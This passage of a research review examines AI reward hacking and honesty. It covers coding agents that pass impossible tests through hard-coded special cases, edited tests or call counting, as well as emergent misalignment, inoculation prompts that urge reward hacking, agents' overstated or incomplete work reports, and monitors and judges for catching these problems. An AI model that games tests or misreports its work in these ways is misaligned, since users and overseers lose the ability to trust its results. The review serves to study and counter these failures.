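The rule accounts only for the buggy programs. Learning to answer "correct" on correct programs also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones. This effect is strongest at the start and fades as the model settles its answers on correct programs. For honesty to rise from the first steps, the ratio must exceed about 2.1 on these two models.

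At ratios between 1 and 2.1, honesty falls before it recovers. At 1.25, the Qwen model labelled 26% of buggy programs as buggy after 10 steps, none after 30, and 39% after 100. A reward of twice *b*, a ratio of 1.47, would probably cause a dip too, since Phi's rate at 1.6 fell from 65% to 24% before recovering to 58%. A developer who stopped training early could wrongly conclude that the reward had failed.

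To test this explanation, the researchers trained the Qwen model at 1.25 on buggy programs alone. The dip disappeared, and the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy after 10 steps. By step 30 it also called every correct program buggy, because its training included no correct programs.

The same spillover limits how high the reward can be. If *r* is high enough, models start calling correct programs buggy, even when the training includes correct programs. The researchers estimated that this starts at a ratio of about 2.2. At 3, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Almost no ratio therefore avoids both the dip and the false alarms.

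Something similar has happened in the training of a commercial model. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

The simple rule also treats *p* as fixed, although a model rewarded only for valid counterexamples gets better at finding them. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker with a random reward, given to attempts, valid or not, with probability equal to the model's starting *p*. The expected reward per attempt was the same at first, but it rose with the model's improvement only under the checker.

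This comparison used Datalog, a simple logic language, instead of code. The model had to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It could support "no" with a list of everything that does follow, which a program can verify, while an unsupported "yes" earned *b*. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty dropped a lot in all four runs with the checker but recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate in those runs had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. In all four runs with the random reward, honesty fell to 1% or less.

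A checker can preserve honesty only near the threshold. At 0.80, bluffs replaced the attempts before the model had improved enough, and every run collapsed with or without the checker.

The collapsed models still contained the information that was now missing from their answers. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of one of the Datalog models. The same classifier, applied to ten collapsed versions of that model, still ranked statements that logically follow above those that don't in 92% to 99% of comparisons.

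### Generous rewards first, smaller ones later

These results suggest starting with a high reward for checked answers, so that the model keeps attempting them and improves, and then lowering it. The cut should be safe once the trained model succeeds often enough to keep *pr*/*b* above 1 at the lower reward.

On the harder of two Datalog tasks, the starting model had a success rate of 0.66, which gave a ratio of 0.92 under the intended reward. In three runs with that reward, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. The researchers then added a first phase that rewarded only answers with a valid proof or list. This raised the success rate to 0.77, which raised the ratio under the same reward to 1.07. In three runs from that model, honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%.

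The researchers did not test the schedule on code. The generous phase would have to be less generous there, because a ratio of 3 made the code models reject correct programs, though it did no obvious harm on the easier Datalog task. The models were all small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps. The comparison of *pr* with *b* should apply to any model trained this way, but the position of the dip and the upper limit depend on the model and the task.

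### Tests that no correct program can pass

Larger models face a similar choice when they write code, because passing the tests pays even if the code is wrong. Suppose a faulty test requires `count_pages("1-3")` to return 4. A correct function returns 3 and fails. A model can still pass by adding a special case:

```
if selection == "1-3":
    return 4
```

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. It uses a language model to alter the tests for 103 programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified. One version changes a single expected result, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and to stop if the tests conflict with it, so any pass counts as cheating.

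GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed result. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that counted calls to a function and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created a type of value that was treated as equal to any text, which satisfied two contradictory tests. Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the cheating.

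In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) reran the puzzles in November 2026 with three current Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All the passes came from special cases on puzzles with a single changed result, and Sonnet passed 43% of those puzzles. No model passed a puzzle with contradictory tests. In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent cheated from the start, writing the special case into its first version of the code before running any test.

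An agent might reasonably treat a test that contradicts the description as a correction to the description. Phan and colleagues similarly object that an obviously impossible task can leave an agent unsure what the user wants. The tasks in their benchmark look achievable, and the context makes clear that the user expects honest work. The benchmark has ten categories, including software, theorem proving, fiction writing and chess. In the software category, an agent has to fix an issue in a project whose saved history contains the official fix, and looking for that fix counts as cheating.

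The AI safety company Gray Swan published another comparison in December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it ran each model five times through 25 scenarios. These include tampering with a scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Its rates for some of the models, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports them, appear in the last column:

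| Model | *CheatBench*, software | *CheatBench*, all ten categories | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% | 50.9% |

The lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a frontier model can cheat rarely, at least in the situations these tests cover. But a low rate on software tasks doesn't predict a low rate elsewhere. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the official fix in the software tasks, yet its overall rate was 72%. Developers may have trained their models not to use this well-known shortcut without changing the broader tendency to cheat.

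Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

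### What else a model learns from cheating

Experiments with open models show that training can cause a model to cheat, though commercial developers rarely publish enough to show whether it did so for a particular model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where cheating earned the reward. The model's cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench puzzles rose from 3% to 38%.

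They also tested whether a model trained to be honest before the coding stage would stay honest. They first trained versions of the model to follow a written set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to cheat on code, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules on other tasks. The earlier training had some lasting effect on tasks unlike the coding ones. For example, on tasks where the prompt reveals a flawed scoring method, such as counting grateful words in a thank-you note, the rule-trained versions cheated less than the original model did after the same coding stage.

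Ghosh cites a 2025 paper from Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which found that a model that learns to cheat in real coding environments can go on to misbehave outside coding too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody trained the model for the other behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the same question and found that misalignment rose clearly, but only in the runs where the model began to cheat.

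One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. A prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for example, says "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this helps the developers find faults in their environments. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules.

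In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Training on documents that describe cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not have this effect, although the model expressed that belief when asked. Inoculation addresses the side effects of cheating but doesn't stop the cheating. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it, so a model can pass ordinary safety tests and still be misaligned.

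### How to make cheating rarer

The easiest countermeasure is a clearer instruction. Zhong and colleagues compared loose prompts with a strict one that told the agent to stop and report any faulty test. They also let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. Ghosh added single sentences to Sonnet's instructions and ran the same 60 puzzles each time.

| Countermeasure | Model and tasks | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
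|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | GPT-5, contradictory puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Option to flag the task for a person | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a person | o3, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |
| "This session is recorded." | Sonnet 5.5, one changed result | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
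| Notice that an AI will review the session | Sonnet 5.5, one changed result | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Instruction not to special-case tests | Sonnet 5.5, one changed result | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The strict prompt worked much better on puzzles than on whole projects, where an agent has more ways to cheat and more to keep track of. The option to flag a task gives the agent a permitted way to finish without passing, much as a reward for "I don't know" does in training. This option helped OpenAI's models far more than Claude Opus 4.1. In Ghosh's tests, the added sentences didn't reduce the number of ordinary puzzles Sonnet solved.

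Instructions don't work reliably on every model, however. Phan and colleagues added reminders such as "Don't cheat!" and found that they often reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when the prompt told it to submit its own work. An instruction also has to anticipate how the model will cheat, and the one that worked best on Sonnet named the exact method of cheating.

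Restricting access to the tests doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved legitimate performance, though agents could still write special cases to pass them. The researchers also found that repair loops, which let models submit several times to fix their code, raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

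Another model can review the work for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' 2025 tests, Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. One agent avoided detection by describing its change as support for older versions of the software. In Ghosh's study, a newer reviewer, Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cases of cheating and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest solutions, but the cheating consisted of simple special cases in short programs.

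All of these measures apply to a finished model, but developers can also prevent cheating from earning a reward during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair a project but found the published fix and copied it. MiMo's developers added training examples based on such cases, removed leaked solutions from the environments, screened tasks for exploits and audited the agents' behaviour throughout training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team adds a monitor that reduces the reward for steps where an agent takes a shortcut. After the team closed the leaks in its environments, attempts that tampered with the tests or fitted the code to the visible ones succeeded less often than average.

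## Do agents report truthfully what they have checked?

An agent that never cheats on a test can still misreport the result. Few users follow every step an agent takes, so most rely on its report to decide whether to accept the code. Another agent that resumes the task later may also rely on that report.

Only a command log can show whether an agent ran the tests it reports. The software that runs the agent keeps this log, which records every command, its output and every edit. The log supports the claim "all tests pass" only if the agent ran the full test suite on the final version of the code and none failed.

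### False claims in real sessions

The most detailed evidence comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They used SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had already searched 20,574 real sessions for points where a developer objected to something the agent had done. Yang and colleagues took the objections about inaccurate reports and kept the cases in which the agent admitted the problem. They could compare 339 of the disputed claims with the records:

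| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the changes to the wrong branch, so they never reached the pull request (the proposed change under review) |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without ruling out the others |
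| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check belonged to an older version |

In most of the published examples, the agent had done real work but overstated what it showed. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it plugs into. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

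These cases can't show how common false reports are, because they include only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted. The researchers therefore annotated one report from each session in a separate random sample. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. For example, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, but filtered its output down to a line that began "Checked 236 files". It then reported "All clean." Biome can print that line even when it finds errors, so the line shows only that the check ran. A later run did find a formatting error, but the claim would have been unfaithful even if the code had been clean.

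The annotators did not count a claim as unfaithful just because it was untested. For example, one agent reported that an install command had created a file. Nobody looked for the file afterwards, but the annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates it. The 37% is not a rate of outright falsehoods, or of lying, since the study didn't examine intent. It may be too low, because some claims remained unresolved and the researchers may have overlooked others.

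After a user challenged a report, the agent spent an average of 12.71 minutes responding and executing to deal with the problem. The median was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. Neither figure includes the time users spent reading and typing, and they sent an average of 4.3 further messages. The agent spent part of its time finishing the work rather than correcting the report. In the case of the miscounted tasks, it also had to correct a project file that contained the wrong total.

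Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often overall, but that a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. The number of inaccurate reports could still have fallen if agents improved faster in other respects.

### Lower rates in staged tests

Two studies that gave agents small, purpose-built projects found far fewer false reports. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared 14 configurations, each a model together with the software that runs it. Each agent received a one-line instruction and a small repository with a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. In 12 runs each, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, did so twice. Twelve runs aren't many, though, and an agent that did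 this a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of not doing it in any of them.

Parikh also compared the final messages with the command logs and flagged agents that said tests had passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most configurations never did.

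Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a file of project rules changes how four agents behave. In 209 final messages from the main experiment, the agents claimed to have completed the task. Dhuri calls such a claim an over-claim if the code passed fewer than half of a set of hidden tests, and confirmed 11 over-claims, all from Codex CLI running GPT-6.1 Sol with the rules file.

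Under one rule, agents had to require a special key for any operation that a user might repeat, such as a payment. Codex applied it to operations for which the task hadn't asked for a key, and the hidden tests never sent one. Codex correctly reported that its own tests passed, and its first message in each affected project mentioned the new requirement. The 11 over-claims came from only four projects, because the mistake in the first step carried over into later ones. They look more like a disputed reading of the instructions than dishonesty.

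Dhuri could read the commands for two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex. They had run the tests before the final message in all 288 steps, so a check of the log would have found nothing wrong with the claim about tests. The weak point with these agents was inferring from passing tests that the task was finished.

| Study | Kind of work | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Real development sessions | Any claim that the records contradict or don't support | 162 of 435 reports (37%) |
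| Parikh | Small repositories, one-line instructions | Taking a shortcut and reporting the job as done | None in 12 runs for most configurations |
| Dhuri | Small repositories, three-step tasks | Claiming completion while failing most hidden tests | 11 of 209 completion claims (5%) |

The definitions probably account for much of the difference. An agent that miscounted files or guessed at the cause of a bug would appear in the first row but not in the other two. Dhuri's measure would also miss an agent that claimed to be finished while failing 40% of the hidden tests.

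Longer work also gives an agent more to get wrong. The real reports contained about six checkable claims each, and many of the errors involved things a small staged project may lack, such as several branches or a live website. SWE-chat appeared in April 2026, so its sessions probably involve older models than the ones Dhuri tested in October. The developers it recorded also chose to publish their logs, so their sessions may not resemble work inside companies.

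### What developers measure themselves

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested them, includes a test of how honestly a model summarises its coding work. According to Digital Applied (2026), 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Such a high rate for Sonnet 4.6 suggests that the test puts models in situations that invite misreporting, so the 4.6% is probably not an estimate of how often Fable 5 misreports its work in ordinary use.

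The same card also describes problems in everyday work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's review of 886 real sessions inside Anthropic, which identified six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A good score on an honesty test evidently doesn't rule this out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reviews the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again has separate sections on honesty and on impossible tasks.

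OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. These flags cover more than false reports, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's rate. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This makes the command log more valuable, because it records what the agent did whether or not the model wrote about it.

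Outside tests of Google's Gemini CLI gave mixed results. Its messages did not match its logs in more than a quarter of Parikh's runs, but none of its 52 completion claims in Dhuri's main experiment was an over-claim. The two studies used different Gemini models and counted different things.

### Matching claims with log entries

Suppose an agent has repaired the `count_pages` function, which counted overlapping pages twice. The (made-up) log has four entries:

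```
1  edit  pages.py
2  run   pytest tests/test_pages.py   -> 3 passed
3  edit  pages.py
4  run   git push origin fix-pages    -> pushed commit 4f2a
```

The agent reports that it changed the function, that all tests pass, that the fix is on the pull request, that overlapping ranges had caused the wrong totals, and that the function now handles every selection. To check the report, a program or a person splits it into separate claims, finds the log entries that bear on each one, and compares what the entries establish with what the agent claimed:

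| Claim | Entries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the function | 1, 3 | The log supports an edit to the file, and the saved changes show which function |
| All tests pass | 2 | Goes beyond the log, because the agent ran one test file, and did so before the last edit |
| The fix is on the pull request | 4 | Open until somebody looks up which commit the pull request contains |
| Overlapping ranges caused the wrong totals | None | The log can't settle it |
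| The function handles every selection | 2 | The log can't settle it |

Simple rules can handle part of this work. If a report contains the words "tests pass", a program can search the log for a full test run after the last edit. Parikh's comparison similarly used counts and fixed lists of phrases. But phrase lists miss some claims because agents word their reports freely, so Dhuri also read many of the messages. The log must also be detailed enough to check a claim against. In Dhuri's study, Gemini CLI's output gave the number of tool calls but not the commands, so it couldn't show whether the agent had run the tests.

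*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes tools that link each claim in a report to evidence from the session, including some that record the link as the agent writes the claim. A program could then at least confirm that the cited evidence exists and is newer than the last edit.

Judging whether the evidence supports the wording usually takes a person or a language model. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. It reads a report and the records that preceded it, picks out the checkable claims and judges each one, guided by the four categories. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

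| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for unfaithful claims and another for faithful ones, then averages the two. The average makes both methods look better at judging unfaithful claims than they are, because faithful claims are much more common and easier to judge. On unfaithful claims alone, the methods score 88.91% and 67.92%.

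In one case the agent claimed that a list used infinite scrolling, but its code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, which the baseline missed. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its score. A language model that judges reports also lacks the independence of a registry lookup. If developers used its verdicts as a training reward, agents might learn to evade it, much as they can learn to bluff when nobody checks an answer.

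A check that starts from the report can't find what the agent left out. In nine runs of Dhuri's security tasks, the agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model used an access token it had found in the repository, and in three of those runs its final message didn't mention this. To catch such omissions, a program has to start from the log. It can list the entries a user would want to know about, such as deletions and uses of credentials, and look for each one in the report.

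Claims of completeness are harder to check, because a log records what the agent did, not everything the task required. They were the most common problem among the admitted cases, accounting for 110 of the 339 claims. One agent had to change how a web page handled domain names. It updated a form, built the program successfully and reported that all changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still worked the old way. To find the omission, a checker had to know what the user wanted and search the project for every place that needed the change.

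An agent has to run an experiment to establish what caused a fault. A later version of the silent audio player did play sound, but it bypassed several components at once, so it didn't show which one was at fault. The log can show whether an agent tested one explanation against another. If the agent didn't, the cause remains a guess even when the repair works, and an accurate report would describe the repair as tested and the cause as unconfirmed.

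## Does checking stay cheaper than writing?

FaithDetector used a language model to judge whether a log supports a claim, and most questions that a lookup or test can't settle need a similar judgement. For models to oversee other models this way, checking a piece of work has to take less work than redoing it. This is clearly true of some problems. Splitting a large number into its two prime factors can take years of computing, but multiplying the factors to check the answer takes an instant. OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team disagree about whether checking code is also easier than writing it.

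### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its Codex models to review code. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. CriticGPT, its 2024 predecessor, was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't practical for everyday use.

Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides how a change affects the rest of the project. Suppose a developer changes `count_pages` to return a list of pages instead of a number. The new function may look fine by itself. To find the problem, a reviewer has to search the project for code that still expects a number, then run it to confirm that it fails. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access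 to the whole project and let it run code. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth making only if this value is positive:

```
value =  P(correct) × cost saved
       - cost of checking the comment
       - P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
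```

Suppose a developer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm costs another 10 minutes in distraction and lost trust. With these made-up costs, four possible comments have the following values:

| Comment | Chance that it is correct | Time saved if correct | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible data loss | 10% | 480 minutes | +34 minutes |
| Likely ordinary bug | 50% | 60 minutes | +20 minutes |
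| Unlikely ordinary bug | 20% | 60 minutes | −1 minute |
| Typing error in a code comment | 95% | 2 minutes | −3.6 minutes |

The reviewer should mention the data loss, which is probably a false alarm, and leave out the typing error, which is almost certainly real. The formula also shows that each comment still takes a person's effort. A reviewer that follows the formula will leave out many real problems it is unsure about, so a lack of comments is weak evidence that the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

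The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both. That matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it could learn to avoid its own checks. But the 46% and 53% measure only how useful the comments were. If the reviewer missed the same subtle bugs that Codex tends to write, it would not comment on them, and the 46% would stay the same.

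The best evidence that checking takes fewer tokens than writing comes from an experiment in which Trębacz and colleagues varied how many tokens a reviewer could use for thinking. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many the newer reviewer found at each token budget. It found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms.

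However, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank. The test set also favours checking on a small budget, since it contains only problems that a model had already found. It can't be used to estimate the budget needed to find the others.

### The Qwen team's objection

*The Verification Horizon*, which the Qwen team published in June 2026, argues that the old advantage of checking is reversing for coding agents. Agents can now easily produce complex code that looks right, and it has become harder to confirm that the code does what the user wanted. The team judges a checking signal by three criteria:

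- Scalability: whether it is cheap enough to produce in the amounts that training needs.
- Faithfulness: how much of the user's intent it captures.
- Robustness: whether it stays accurate on varied inputs and when a model is training to score well on it.

Most signals meet two of three criteria: scalability, faithfulness to the intent and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but capture only a small part of the intent. A language model acting as judge can capture more of it at scale, but a model in training learns to exploit the judge. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them. The team tried four kinds of reward, which rely increasingly on open-ended judgement.

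The first was tests, with two additions. One was an agent that filtered out training tasks with unclear requests or tests that didn't match the request. It was better at judging clarity than at judging the match, which requires working out what the tests actually cover. The other was the monitor that penalises shortcuts. The team had already removed many leaks from the training environments, but attempts in which an agent retrieved a published solution still passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. These are the results with and without the monitor, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench:

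| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better if judged by the tests alone. The 0.6% is probably too low, because the same monitor penalised shortcuts in training and counted them afterwards, so it would count any new trick it missed as honest work. To reduce this risk, the team regularly had another agent inspect recent attempts for new shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor's list.

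The second reward was for websites, whose code can run without errors even when the site looks bad or responds wrongly to a click. A language model scored each site against a checklist averaging 26 items. It ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of sites can produce a reliable ranking of models, but a user who wants to know whether one particular site works has only a single, unreliable verdict.

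When judges looked only at code and screenshots, models also learned during training to raise their scores by writing increasingly long code. The team replaced these judges with one that clicks through the site in a real browser and scores what happens, and code length then stayed stable. When the team used this judge to select training examples, human evaluators' score for an unfinished Qwen model rose from 78 to 84.

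Users supplied the third reward. The team analysed 125,528 recorded work sessions, mostly by having a language model label each of the user's replies as approval, rejection or neither. Only 3.5% of replies expressed approval, and 20% expressed rejection. Discarding the rejected work made the trained model worse, presumably because much of that code was still useful. Ordinary training on the same sessions produced a score of 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while a method that trained the model to make rejected work less likely and approved work more likely produced 59.8%. Users know best what they want, but they can reject only the mistakes they notice.

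The last reward was for building a whole project from a written description. An agent turned the description into a checklist, examined the finished project and scored it. Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it. Some repaired bugs before scoring the project, and some explained away failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects, as measured by the original project's tests, on 67% of tasks, up from 58%. Even longer instructions lowered the share to 60%.

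Claude Opus 4.7 was the best judge the team tried, choosing correctly for 70% of tasks. But the 30 projects it gave top marks averaged only 0.72 out of 1 on the original tests. Using a judge to select training data helped a little. A model trained on 9,139 selected examples scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of random examples. A model trained on all 19,050 examples, with no judge, scored 24.8.

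The team concludes from these experiments that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. Every checker measures a stand-in for what the user wants, and where the two differ, training pushes a model to pass the check rather than do what the user wants. Developers therefore have to keep rebuilding the checker alongside the model.

The experiments support this for judges and for tests of whole tasks, but not for every check, because a stronger model still can't make a wrong counterexample valid. An exact check like this one still leaves other claims unchecked, and a model will make those claims instead whenever they earn more reward.

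The Qwen team also didn't compare the effort of checking with that of writing, so its results don't contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI measured the effort of finding a fault, for which one good guess and one failing run can be enough. The Qwen team is concerned with showing that no important faults remain, which requires knowing everything the user wanted. Finding a fault can stay easy even as ruling out all important faults becomes harder.

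### Judges that learn from test results

A judge that could recognise failed work without tests would help with the second problem. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the full record of an agent's work and decide whether the agent had solved the task. GPT-5.5 first compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and explained the differences, and the judge was trained on 10,390 of these explanations. Hu and Chong then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the judge's verdict matched the test results and −1 when it didn't.

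| | Correct verdicts | Failed attempts caught | Successful attempts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 0.3% | 85% |
| After the explanations | 66% | 62% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 64% | 85% |

Two thirds of the 43,445 test cases were successes, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 66%. The gain from training is therefore smaller than the rise from 57% to 78% suggests. The trained judge approved 29,777 attempts, and 18% of those had failed, compared with 34% of all attempts. The judge is useful for choosing which work to inspect first, but too unreliable for accepting work uninspected. On one of the three sources of tasks, it was right 62% of the time, which is worse than approving everything.

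The judge also can't be more reliable than the tests used to train it, because it learns to approve any wrong patch they accept. All the attempts came from one older model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and a stronger agent's mistakes might be harder to spot. Hu and Chong haven't yet compared their judge with frontier models, which may do better.

Language models also tend to favor their own work when they act as judges. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more advanced models were no less biased and were sometimes more biased.

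The bias matters because even the strongest models can produce inadequate work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. A judge that favours its own output could approve such work anyway. A judge from a different company might avoid some of the bias, but models from different companies can make the same errors, such as the 104 package names that five models all invented.

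### What a registry lookup has that other checks lack

A registry lookup is easy for four reasons. It has an outside reference, it gives an exact answer, it costs almost nothing, and its answer doesn't depend on the model that made the claim. Harder kinds of oversight have only some of these properties:

| | Outside reference | Exact answer | Low cost | Independence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
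| Registry lookup | Yes | Yes, on existence | Yes | Yes, unless the model can publish packages |
| Code review | Partly, from tests and documentation | Only for faults that a run can demonstrate | Cheap for the reviewer, less so for people | Weak if the same model writes and reviews |
| Research results | Rarely | For the score, but not for what it means | Often no, because experiments need repeating | Only if somebody else repeats or inspects the work |
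| Long tasks | Rarely for the whole task | Only for parts | No | Depends on who judges the whole |

Even a package registry is an independent reference only while the model being checked can't change it. In Anthropic's security test, Claude Mythos 5 published a package under a name that was missing from the registry, after which a lookup would have found it.

Code review is most like a lookup when the reviewer can run the code, because a failing run can confirm a suspected bug without relying on the reviewer's judgement. This probably explains part of the benefit that OpenAI saw from execution. Running the code doesn't help with questions such as whether a design will be hard to maintain.

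Adding a human reviewer doesn't fully restore independence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysts went with the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. The researchers had chosen that option at random, so its merits can't explain such a high rate. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, but a person who follows it this often adds little as a second opinion.

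Research results can be hard to check even with an exact score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better training method. The reference was a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. For example, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, reporting only the best of ten runs adds about 1.5 points on average.

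Fable's report barely mentioned the repeated runs and Sol's didn't mention them at all, so researchers had to go through the records to separate real gains from luck. After they also allowed for Sol's slower training, its method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The reference then became much less useful, because newer models had apparently learned the paper's method from their training data.

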